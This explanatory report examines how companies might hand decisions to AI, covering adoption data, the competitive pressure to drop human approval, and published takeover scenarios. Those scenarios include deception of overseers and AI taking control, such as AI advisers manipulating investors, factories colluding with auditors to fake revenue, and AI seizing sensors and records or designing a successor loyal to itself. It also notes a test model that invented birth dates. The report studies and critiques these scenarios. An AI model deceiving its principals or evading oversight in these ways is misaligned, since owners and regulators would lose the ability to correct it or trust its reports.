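Human direction may also not become nominal at any fixed step. Aghion and Tirole begin by observing that shareholders have limited control over boards, that top executives may dominate the boards, and that the executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. Nominal direction is therefore common even in companies run entirely by people. E, e and α also differ from one decision to the next. People could lose control of routine pricing while AI is still only assisting staff, and keep control of acquisitions after AI has replaced most managers. An AI with a seat on the board may have less real authority than an ordering program that nobody checks.

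This last answer is the most accurate, because real authority depends on who knows what, and the steps only describe who does which job. But it doesn't help a board much with planning. In an established company like the distributor, human direction is most likely to become nominal when AI replaces middle managers, because people then lose most of their capacity to review and the knowledge needed to run the firm without AI. This conclusion is based on arithmetic and studies of individual reviewers, not on observations of companies going through all four steps.

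### Can owners still steer?

Owners have always directed their companies through other people. A shareholder in a car company can't design an engine and doesn't approve purchase orders, but she can help elect directors, who set goals and budgets and dismiss a chief executive who does badly. On this view, an owner who replaces human managers with AI still directs the company, but through AI instead of people. She can still cap the cash tied up in inventory, ban purchases above $50,000, and require a profit. *Behavioural feasible set* describes this as the stable premise of theories of delegation: the organization ultimately sets its own limits and can revise them.

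AI might even be easier to steer than human managers. It can keep a record of every action, and the owner can test it on thousands of invented situations before it spends any money. If she lowers the reserve of brake pads from 200 sets to 150, the agent won't quietly keep to the old number, as a stubborn warehouse manager might.

However, limits work only if somebody can write down what matters. Human managers learn the reasons behind an instruction from colleagues and years in the company. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that with AI, the principal has to spell out those reasons beforehand, in a form the agent can follow and the principal can inspect later. An owner who asks only for profit may forget to say that the company never abandons a small garage during a shortage.

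People also seem to be worse at writing rules than at judging cases. In the permission experiment above, some participants wrote a policy for the agent in advance instead of approving every action. In the first batch, they blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than participants who approved each action. The policy group had only 16 people, and the margin of error puts the gap between about 10 and 40 points. They also wrote their rules for a single experiment, while a company can improve its rules for years.

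Owners of ordinary companies benefit when their employees disagree. A finance director may warn the board about the chief executive's favorite project, and a planner may tell a journalist about dangerous parts. If one AI model fills all these roles, the owner may hear the same account of the business from every department. She can reduce this risk by using different models, paying an outside firm to count the stock, and calling a few customers herself. She would then set the goals and have some way to learn if the AI missed them, which is more than many shareholders have now.

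## How fast competition could push firms through the steps

A company that has people check its AI has to pay them and wait for their answers, so a rival that does neither may be able to undercut it. This pressure could push firms through the steps as firms copy rivals that automate, automated firms outgrow the others, and new firms start with almost no staff. AI use is spreading quickly, but firms still mostly use it to assist staff.

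### Firms copy their rivals

The figures below on how many firms use AI come from national statistical offices. The Finnish figures are from Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026), and the German ones are from Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The American figures are from a Census Bureau survey. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tracks the survey's results for all employers, and Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026) tracks them for the largest ones.

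| Firms | Earlier share using AI | Latest share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 38% (2025) | 55% (spring 2026) |
| Germany, at least 10 employees | 26% (2025) | 37% (2026) |
| United States, all employers | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (early October 2026) |
| United States, at least 250 employees | About 30% (February 2026) | 40.7% (October 2026) |

Assuming no firm stopped using AI, about 15% of the German firms that had not been using it started to in one year, as did 27% of the Finnish ones. If Germany keeps adding 11 percentage points a year, more than half of its firms will use AI by 2028. Across the EU, the share rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to data.europa.eu.

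These counts treat a firm that uses AI for one small task the same as a firm that lets AI run its purchasing. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that among American firms using AI in the winter of 2025–26, 57% had it in three or fewer business functions and 66% used it only to help people with their tasks. Only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of AI. Slightly more (2.3%) reported that AI had increased their employment, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

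Surveys of executives show much wider use. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. The figures differ partly because the Census Bureau's main figure gives a two-person shop as much weight as a corporation. Weighting firms by employment raises the American share for that winter from 18% to 32%. But the executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years.

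Adoption figures can't show how much of this is copying, since a product that gets cheaper and better would spread even if firms ignored each other. But they show that firms in some industries feel little urgency. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts use in May at 39.7% in the information sector and about 14% in retail. Wholesalers like the parts distributor also use AI less than the average American firm, according to Modern Distribution Management's *Census*. Friesen's *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* (2026) reports that 52.7% of businesses in Canada have no plans to use AI, although planned use has more than doubled since 2024.

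Firms have become better at predicting their own AI use. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis comparison of firms' expected and actual use. In 2023, firms' expectations implied that AI use would grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI six months later, and just over 21% were.

### Automated firms outgrow the others

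Automated firms could also take over a market by growing faster, without anyone copying them. Suppose they start with 5% of sales and conventional firms have 95%, a ratio of 1 to 19. If the automated firms' growth rate is higher by a constant *g*, that ratio is multiplied by e^(*gt*) after *t* years. The two groups have equal sales when e^(*gt*) = 19, which takes ln(19)/*g* years, or about 2.94/*g*.

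The last column of the table also assumes that conventional firms copy the automated ones, automating at a rate of 5% of their remaining sales a year. The automated share *s* then rises at the rate (1 − *s*)(*gs* + 0.05).

| Growth advantage *g*, per year | Years from 5% to 50% of the market, no copying | Years with some copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |

A little copying matters a lot when automated firms have only a small growth advantage. If they grow ten percentage points faster, copying cuts the wait by more than 20 years.

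This is an illustration, not a forecast. The actual shift would be slower if the advantage faded once rivals bought the same AI, or if automated firms couldn't expand quickly enough. For example, with *g* at 1, automated firms' share would grow from 5% to 12.5% in the first year, so automated parts distributors would need two and a half times as much stock in a market of constant size. The shift would be faster if AI kept improving and *g* rose, or if conventional firms went bankrupt or sold themselves to automated ones.

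There is little evidence yet of a large *g*. *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Babina and colleagues, which found that sales grew faster at American firms that invested in AI, mainly because they developed more new products. Those firms also hired more people, so they are not examples of AI replacing staff. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) finds that AI use is associated with higher labor productivity, and the Census Bureau paper finds that firms with broader use perform better commercially. But this may be because successful firms have more money to spend on AI.

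Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise their firms' output by an average of 0.8% over the next three years. If automated firms outgrew their rivals by only that much every three years, they would need more than 1,000 years to go from 5% to 50% of a market. A firm that replaced most of its staff with AI might gain far more, but too few firms have done so to measure the gain.

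### New firms start with almost no staff

A founder who uses AI from the first day has nobody to dismiss and no old procedures to replace. Cai and colleagues studied more than 12 million Chinese firms registered between 2021 and 2024. Within each city, they compared small areas that had produced AI patents before 2020 with small areas that had not. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, the areas with AI patents each gained about five more new firms per quarter than the others, adding up to 6.0% of all new firms in the country. The whole increase came from small firms, and founding teams shrank.

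But starting a firm is easier than building a good one. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) examined more than 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website for presenting new digital products. By 2025, launches by solo founders had grown nearly 90% more than launches by teams. However, many of the new solo products were short-lived experiments, and teams increased their share of the highest-ranked products.

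Revenue per employee shows how much a small staff can sell. Web Strategist's *Lean Unicorn Club* (2025) gives an average of $3.4 million for ten lean AI start-ups, compared with $610,000 for traditional subscription software companies. A high average is expected because the ten were chosen for being lean and successful. Sulat's *Cursor just hit $2 billion ARR in 26 months* puts the maker of the programming tool Cursor at about $6.7 million per employee, based on annualized revenue of $2 billion and just over 300 employees. But the staff count dates from November 2025, and the revenue figure is more recent. If the company had grown to 400 people by the later date, the result would be $5 million.

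Epoch AI, a research group, has the same problem with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies have remarkably high revenue per employee, but Epoch AI has to estimate their current headcount from older reports. The revenue figures can also be misleading. Fortune (2025) warns that some start-ups count pilot projects and one-time deals as recurring revenue.

A company can also have high revenue per employee because other companies do the work, as they did for Lewis Galoob Toys. Cursor similarly relies partly on other developers' AI models.

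New firms would find this harder in a physical business. Suppose the parts distributor has sales of $100 million a year. A new rival with no executives, middle managers or stock planners would save about $5.8 million in wages, before paying for its AI. It could charge almost 6% less, which is a serious advantage in wholesale, but it would still need warehouses, stock and drivers.

### When waiting for approval loses the sale

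Competition puts especially strong pressure on human approval because a delay can lose a sale even when the decision is right. Suppose the distributor's AI writes 200 price quotes a day and a manager checks each one within an hour. One quote in 100 contains a mistake that would cost $500, and she catches 60% of these, so her checks save $600 a day. The quotes earn an average profit of $40 each, or $8,000 a day.

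If rivals also take an hour, the delay costs nothing. But once their agents answer in two minutes and garages take the first good offer, the distributor might lose a quarter of this profit, or $2,000 a day. When the delay costs more than 7.5% of the profit, the checks cost more than they save, even if the AI makes as many mistakes as before. The distributor would then have a reason to check only the largest quotes, where a mistake costs more.

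If every distributor took an hour to check, none would lose sales as a result, but each could gain by being the first to stop. Competition also drives automation in Andrew Critch's scenarios.

Competition in financial markets has already pushed firms to delegate decisions to programs. In 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, noted that estimates typically attributed at least half of share trading to high-frequency traders, whose programs send orders without a person approving each one. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studied brief price gaps between two investments that track the same American share index. A trader can profit from a gap by buying the cheaper investment and selling the other. The median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, while a person needs about 200 milliseconds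 to react to a signal. The profit available from each gap stayed about the same, so competition mainly raised the speed a trader needed to capture it.

A firm that trades this fast can also lose money quickly. On August 1, 2012, a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders into the market, and the firm lost about $460 million in roughly 45 minutes. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but nobody acted on them.

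Regulators responded with automatic safeguards rather than bringing back human approval of each trade. A 2010 SEC rule requires brokers to have automatic limits that block dangerous orders, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking it. American exchanges also pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves too far too fast. The pause applies to every trader at once, so nobody loses business by waiting.

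Trading is an extreme case because the product is standardized, the whole transaction is electronic, and the result is often clear within seconds. Few of the distributor's decisions are like that, and choosing a supplier isn't. Trading firms also kept people to choose strategies and set limits. The precedent suggests that competition can quickly end human approval of routine decisions, but it doesn't show that firms will also replace their executives.

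### What slows firms down

A company may have to reorganize before it benefits from a new technology, and that can take decades. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how American factories switched to electricity. Electric motors provided about 5% of the factories' mechanical power around 1900, nearly 20 years after the first power stations opened, and took another two decades to reach half. In the growth model above, this rate corresponds to a *g* of about 0.15.

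Steam-powered factories had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. At first, many owners just replaced the engine with a big electric motor. The largest gains came later, when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the building around the flow of work. Owners whose old factories still ran well had little reason to hurry.

AT&T took even longer to automate. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation* (2021), explain that inventors developed automatic switching in the 1880s, but AT&T began replacing its telephone operators only in the late 1910s and did not finish for decades. Call switching affected almost every other part of the business, so the company had to change those parts too. AT&T was close to a monopoly for much of this time, so it is a good example of how slowly a firm can automate when its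 customers have no alternative.

Reorganization can also make a technology look worse than it is. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) point out in *The Productivity J-Curve* that companies first spend time and money on training, new procedures and software, which statistics mostly don't count as investment. Measured productivity may therefore fall before it rises. The executives who reported no effect from AI could be in this early dip, or AI could have done little for them, and at first the two cases look the same.

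AI may spread faster than electric motors did, because a company can install it without putting up a new building. AI agents can also do some of the reorganizing, for example by rewriting old software and documenting procedures.

Bottlenecks also limit the pace, because speeding up one part of the work leaves the rest as slow as before. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has applied this argument to coding at Anthropic. If half of a team's time goes to coding and the rest can't be sped up, even instant coding would at most double the team's output. This fits the finding that AI raised programmers' coding activity far more than their software releases. Kim and colleagues similarly conclude that as starting a venture gets easier, the bottlenecks move to developing the product and coordinating the work.

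Customers may also resist. In a Gartner survey published in 2024, 64% of customers said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. Some may change their minds if service from a person costs more. Legal risk also slows firms, because a company that has to pay for its chatbot's false promises, as Air Canada did, has a reason to keep people involved. Many countries also require directors to be human.

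Some firms hand too much work to AI and then have to restore human jobs. The payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive said that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people for customer service. In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia withdrew 45 job cuts linked to a new voice bot and admitted that it had misjudged whether it needed the staff. Neither company gave up on AI, so these reversals are better evidence of a delay than of a permanent limit.

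### How fast AI itself is improving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of the pace of AI development at a leading company. METR staff spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

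METR's main measurement uses an index that combines many AI benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores for Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gives 1.4. METR tentatively estimates that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

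Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the report to imply that the unpublished case is stronger. He writes that a naive extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, less than a year away.

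An expert panel gave much later dates for a broader milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey asked when most panelists would agree that a commercial AI system can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of each occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

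The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, gave a median of 2047. Simply multiplying the experts' median answers gives about a 40% chance by 2050.

These forecasts may already be out of date. The panel answered six months before METR published its assessment, and progress on another of the panel's questions was faster than many panelists expected. Their median forecasts for the longest software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 were between three and four hours. METR measured a model at three hours and six minutes on May 8, more than seven months before the end of that period.

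Companies can adopt AI before or after it reaches a given capability milestone. A distributor can replace its stock planners once AI plans stock well enough, which could happen decades before AI reaches the panel's milestone of beating top professionals in every office occupation. But a company may wait years after AI can do a job, because it has to reorganize the work, satisfy regulators and work out who is to blame for mistakes. Faster AI research mainly shortens the wait for the technology. It shortens the delay in adoption only to the extent that AI helps with those changes.

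### Which steps and firms could move fastest

Firms are likely to move through some steps much faster than others. The paces in this table are judgments about established firms in rich countries, and they could be much too slow if AI development keeps accelerating.

| Step | Main pressure | Main brake | Likely pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistance to staff | The tools are cheap and rivals have them too | Some firms see no use for them | Most firms within a few years |
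| 2. Replacement of workers | Lower wages and faster replies | Reorganizing the work | Several years in offices, longer for physical work |
| 3. Replacement of middle managers | Approvals that delay sales | Disputes, coaching and accountability | Quick for routine approvals, perhaps a decade or more for the whole job |
| 4. Replacement of executives | Rivals that make better or faster decisions | Law, owners' trust and results that take years to judge | Slow and uncertain in large firms |

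Small online businesses could go through all four steps within a few years, because they have few staff and their customers can easily switch. Firms that sell standardized products at prices that change by the minute will face the most pressure to drop approvals. The distributor should change more slowly, because rivals have to build warehouses before they can take many of its customers. Hospitals, utilities and near-monopolies face less competition or more regulation, and may keep people in most roles long after AI could replace them.

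More firms using AI would not by itself show that companies are moving through the later steps faster. Several other figures would be more informative:

- **Job cuts due to AI.** Only 2% of American firms reported any in the winter of 2025–26. The Census Bureau paper found that firms with AI in more business functions were more likely to report them, so this share could rise as use deepens.
- **Use beyond assistance.** The share of AI-using firms that only help staff with it, now 66%, would fall.
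- **Market share of firms with few employees.** Growth in ordinary industries such as wholesale would mean more than another record at an AI start-up.
- **Decisions per human approval.** A company whose AI made 20 decisions for each one a person approved, and then 200, would be changing quickly even if it dismissed nobody. Companies rarely publish this figure.

Changes in question wording can also affect the American figures. The Census Bureau broadened its main question on AI in November 2025, and measured use rose from about 10% to about 18%. According to Willison, the survey has asked firms about "Super Intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence since October 19, 2026, because of an executive order. A sudden change in the next results could be due to the new term.

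## Scenarios that describe firms passing to full AI operation

No large company has gone through all four steps, so the only accounts of the full sequence are fiction and speculation. Some end with human extinction and others with people living comfortably without work. The most detailed account about companies is the "Production Web", a story published in March 2021 by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher and former algorithmic stock trader.

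### The Production Web

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells the story in several versions. In the first, AI replaces managers before engineers:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Competing software companies use it to build "management assistants", which study a firm's cash flow, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions.
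2. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them and even settle some conflicts. It spreads to nearly every industry and sometimes replaces chief executives. Firms that automate less of their decision-making fall behind.
3. Mostly automated firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities trade with each other and with new robotic manufacturers. Together they form the production web, a network that needs nothing from companies outside it.
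4. One firm builds an engineering assistant that can also improve the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the workers at most firms in the network. The workers leave with generous retirement packages.
5. The firms sell people plenty of cheap goods. Human-run banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they need for an audit.
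6. Board members can no longer tell whether the firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. It is hard to prove harm in court, because antitrust law looks at consumer welfare and prices are very low.
7. People finally agree that the firms' goals conflict with human survival, but by then they depend on the firms, whose facilities are well defended. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out, and humanity dies.

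The second version ends the same way, but the first product is a coding assistant. Engineers automate their own jobs, and some chief technology officers lose theirs. Automation reaches management later, when one firm builds software that decides what to make next and instructs the coding software.

In the third version, automation again starts with management, but some banks automate themselves and keep the firms as customers. Regulators demand detailed reports on what the firms spend and how it benefits society. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract automated firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow them or fall behind. People ask their governments to shut the network down, but that would mean a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them. This version also ends in extinction.

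### Why Critch thinks the order doesn't matter

Critch compares the process to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning that it survives disturbances and depends little on who does which part.

In the Production Web, competition to produce more, faster, drives firms to automate. If a firm automates its engineers' work but keeps its human managers, the managers become the slowest part of the business, and the firm gains by automating their work next. If banks can't keep up, either the firms find a way around them or the banks automate too. Making one AI system safe or closing one company would not be enough to stop this process, because others would carry on. Critch wants researchers to look for ways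 to reduce the competitive pressure as well.

The three versions illustrate this claim but don't test it. Critch changes who does what, but in every version competition is strong, regulation fails, and the firms end up with no reason to protect people. The story would end differently if regulators succeeded.

The order could also affect the chance of stopping the process partway, because a firm that still has its frontline staff can more easily go back to human managers.

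### Would an aligned firm still serve its shareholders?

An AI system is aligned with someone to the extent that it does what that person wants. In the comments on Critch's post, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that the AI systems in the story are simply misaligned with their own users. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, developed the objection by arguing that a firm run by an aligned AI would also automate everything, trade with other automated firms, and produce as efficiently as it could, but would use the proceeds to benefit its shareholders, who presumably want to stay alive. He added that if the board was confused about what was happening, an aligned chief executive could explain it to them.

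Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition can weaken it. In his scenario, an AI chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that its decisions are what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to go ahead without them, even if the AI warns that its decisions will suit the directors less well. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement.

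Critch also warned against treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect. If each decision made without the board preserved 99.99% of what the owners want, only about 37% would be left after 10,000 decisions (0.9999^10,000). If the board corrected the AI after every 1,000 decisions, the figure would never fall below about 90%. The example assumes that small errors accumulate instead of canceling out.

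Christiano answered that an AI that keeps the board happy while drifting away from what the board really wants is a standard case of misalignment. He also thought that looking after people costs too little to decide the competition. He estimated that if most firms reinvested 99% of their income and one reinvested 95%, that firm's share of the world economy would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, the share would fall by only about 31%.

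Carl Shulman, who also works on AI risk, added that the leading powers already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than human extinction. He argued that governments with honest AI advisers would hear about the danger in time and could agree to stop it. Critch was not persuaded. He estimated at least a 10% chance that this century two or more cultures will gradually give up control of their technology until humanity dies out, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single AI system.

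Another commenter pointed out that a higher share price does not always benefit shareholders. A company can raise its price by polluting the town where a shareholder lives. An AI that faithfully maximizes the share price would therefore not necessarily protect the shareholders.

The objection shows that competition alone doesn't produce the ending, because somebody's AI also has to drift or follow a bad instruction. Critch's reply gives a plausible reason why owners might allow this. Its strength depends on how much the meetings slow the company down. Approving every price quote can lose a company sales, but a board that meets four times a year to discuss goals delays very little.

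### Stories that start with staff, factories or AI research

Marshall Brain's *Manna* (2003), which predates the Production Web, also describes software replacing managers before workers. The story begins at a fast-food chain, where a program tells employees what to do through headsets. The program replaces middle managers, and other chains install it to compete. Later versions fire employees who arrive late and hire contractors in less than ten seconds. The program eventually manages about half of American workers, but executives never take instructions through headsets.

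More than a decade later, robots replace many of the workers, and the novella follows two societies. The United States houses its unemployed in cheap dormitories, while a community in Australia shares what its robots produce. In a review, Widerquist reads the novella as a thought experiment about how society might react when machines do almost all the work.

Part of this has since happened. Fortune's *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (2026) describes a trial in 500 American restaurants, in which an AI voice called Patty talks to employees and the system tracks how friendly they are to customers. Patty alerts the manager when the Diet Coke runs low, whereas Brain's program has replaced the manager.

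In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a battery company that replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with software. Each change is profitable. If the company's owners and customers are automated too, it can keep growing without serving anyone. Alexander calls a network of such companies an ascended economy.

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two kinds of failure, without a fixed order of automation. In the first part, AI keeps getting better at reaching goals that are easy to measure, such as profit, and these goals diverge from what people care about. Investors own increasingly profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money is changing the world. In the second part, some AI systems seek influence and behave well until a crisis lets them stop. Leaders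 may then find that they have only "nominal authority".

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) starts with AI running factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. People soon can't judge a factory's design, so they judge its results. When a factory colludes with its auditors to report false revenue, people add more checks, which work for a while. Human chief executives still decide how to delegate, but they get their talking points from AI. Eventually, machines take control of the sensors and records, so the reports stay favorable whatever happens to people.

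Two works from 2023 are more theoretical. *TASRA*, by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, classifies large-scale risks from AI by who is responsible for them. It retells the Production Web as an example of harm for which nobody is uniquely accountable. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems vary, that companies copy the successful ones, and that competition therefore favors systems that replace people, deceive them and gain power.

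Selection could also favor honest systems if buyers can tell which ones are honest, but that isn't guaranteed. In Andon Labs' test of AI-run start-ups, the model that invented birth dates needed less human help than one that refused to invent them.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that companies, governments and culture serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and audiences. Once AI can fill these roles, those institutions have less reason to serve people. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, depends less on its citizens. The paper gives no timetable.

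*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a story with a dated timeline in which an American company called OpenBrain automates programming and then AI research while racing against China. Its AI begins to design a successor that will be loyal to the AI instead of the company. In one ending, the company continues at full speed and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, it slows down and builds systems that people can monitor. The world becomes rich, and a small committee holds enormous power.

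*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, from the same group, describes several rival companies in the United States. A company that slows down loses to the others. But Elaris Labs, one of the rivals, keeps its AI's reasoning readable because it values its reputation for reliability. Competition could favor more oversight in markets where customers pay for reliability.

*What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like* (2025), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, focuses more on how a fully automated company would work than on whether it would be dangerous. Patel sees the ability to copy AI workers as the company's main advantage. Unlike a human manager, the company's best AI could be copied thousands of times, and the company could combine what the copies learn. Copies of an AI chief executive could review far more of the company's decisions than any person could.

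*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by the investment research firm Citrini Research, describes a financial crash. Companies replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI. The people who lost their jobs buy less, so companies cut costs again. American unemployment passes 10% by June 2028, but people are still in charge.

| Scenario | What AI takes over first | What drives the next step | Where people lose direction | How long it takes | How it ends |
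|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | Middle management | Rival chains, then better robots | Workers lose it at once, executives keep it | More than a decade | Dormitories in America, shared plenty in Australia |
| Alexander | Design, then labor, then the chief executive | Profit | When owners and customers are automated too | Not stated | Growth that serves nobody |
| Christiano (2019) | No fixed order | Goals that are easy to measure | Gradually, or in a crisis | Not stated | Loss of control |
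| Critch, retold by Critch and Russell | Management or engineering | Competition between firms | When boards can't judge their own firms | A few years to replace most workers | Extinction |
| Christiano (2021) | Factories, warehouses, shipping | An investment boom and rivalry with China | When people can judge only results | Roughly 3 to 30 years | Death or total loss of power |
| Hendrycks | Whatever AI does more cheaply | Selection of the most competitive AI | As AI takes over human roles | Not stated | Probable loss of control, unless people change the incentives |
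| Kulveit and colleagues | Human work and thinking in general | Competition between firms and between states | When institutions no longer need people | Gradual | Possibly permanent loss of influence |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Programming and AI research | A race with China | When AI designs its own successor | About five years | Extinction, or wealth under a small committee |
| Patel | The whole firm | The advantages of copying | Not his subject | Not stated | Very capable firms |
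| Citrini Research | Office work | Cost-cutting and falling demand | They don't | About two years | Financial crisis |

Competition appears in most rows, but the writers disagree about what AI takes over first. This fits Critch's view that the order is a detail. The agreement about competition is weaker evidence than ten independent forecasts would be. Christiano says Critch's post reminded him to publish his 2021 story, Critch cites Alexander, and Alexander helped write *AI 2027*.

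The good endings depend on choices about ownership or speed. In *Manna*, both societies have similar machines, but the members of the Australian society own theirs. In *AI 2027*, the better ending begins when the company accepts a delay. Critch wrote in the comments that he hopes companies will agree to stop giving up oversight as a way to keep pace with each other.

### Do companies behave as the stories assume?

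In the Production Web scenario, managers willingly automate their own jobs. The evidence mostly suggests that they wouldn't. Pinsonneault and Kraemer found that with earlier computers, it was usually executives who used the technology to cut managers, while middle managers used it to expand their own departments. The scenario would work almost as well if executives imposed the software, but the transition would probably take longer, and someone else would have to automate the executives.

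The scenarios also assume that competition forces rivals to follow a firm that automates. This is clearly true of high-speed trading, where people are too slow to compete. Elsewhere the pressure still looks weak, since few firms have cut jobs because of AI. A reviewer who otherwise praised Critch's post highly thought Critch assumed that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change. He argued that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may object.

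However, AI has not yet been able to run most companies well. If it could run a parts distributor for a tenth of the cost, rivals would have a much stronger reason to do the same. The evidence therefore counts more against a rapid start than against the eventual result.

Several stories also depend on boards or executives noticing the problem too late. Among real companies, Meta and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia changed course quickly, while Boeing took much longer to reverse its outsourcing. But these companies had visible problems, such as unhappy staff or late aircraft. In the stories, profits are high and customers are satisfied, so there are few signs of trouble. A list of reversals would also omit companies that are making this mistake now.

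### Which steps are argued and which are only told

The Production Web gives reasons to expect some of its steps and includes others because the plot requires them.

| Step in the Production Web | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Software can do most of a manager's job | Told: the story starts with the invention |
| Firms that don't automate fall behind | Argued: automated firms make deals faster and produce more cheaply |
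| Automated firms need nothing from other companies | Told |
| Boards give up checking | Argued, mainly in Critch's replies to comments |
| Regulators fail | Partly argued: countries compete to attract firms |
| Nobody can stop the firms | Mostly told: their facilities are well defended and people depend on them |
| The firms use up what people need to live | Told: it follows only if the firms' goals leave people out |

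The early steps are better supported than the later ones, and the extinction at the end has the least support. Firms would have to buy or seize a country's farmland to use it up, and landowners, courts and armies could all obstruct them. *Gradual Disempowerment* does more to explain why a government might not resist, but it addresses governments' incentives over many years and doesn't show that soldiers and judges would do nothing while people starved.

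Hendrycks and Patel mostly make arguments, while *Manna* mostly tells a story. *AI 2027* came with separate forecasts to support its dates. In 2025 a critic who writes as titotal challenged the model behind those dates, and its authors acknowledged some of the mistakes. The sequence of events could still be right even if the dates are wrong, but the error matters for anyone who planned around 2027.

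### Why a detailed story feels likelier than it is

Each added detail makes a story less probable, because one more thing has to be true, but people often find the more detailed story more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The second group gave the higher probability, although a break can happen with or without an invasion.

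A scenario can be unlikely even if each of its steps is likely. For example, if each of the seven steps in the Production Web had an 80% chance (an invented figure) of happening once the earlier ones had, the whole scenario would have about a 21% chance.

Several writers qualify their own scenarios. In his 2019 account, Christiano wrote that any precise vision of catastrophe is highly unlikely. In his 2021 story, alignment is harder, society is more competent, and the outcome is worse than he expects, and he placed the story at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. Holden Karnofsky writes that the stories in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* are meant more to help readers visualize the possibilities than to argue for them.

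Critch would respond that many different stories can lead to the same outcome, which makes the outcome more likely than any one of them. Ten mutually exclusive stories with a 2% chance each give their shared outcome a 20% chance. Skeptics can also make almost any event look impossible by dividing it into enough steps and assigning each one a modest probability.

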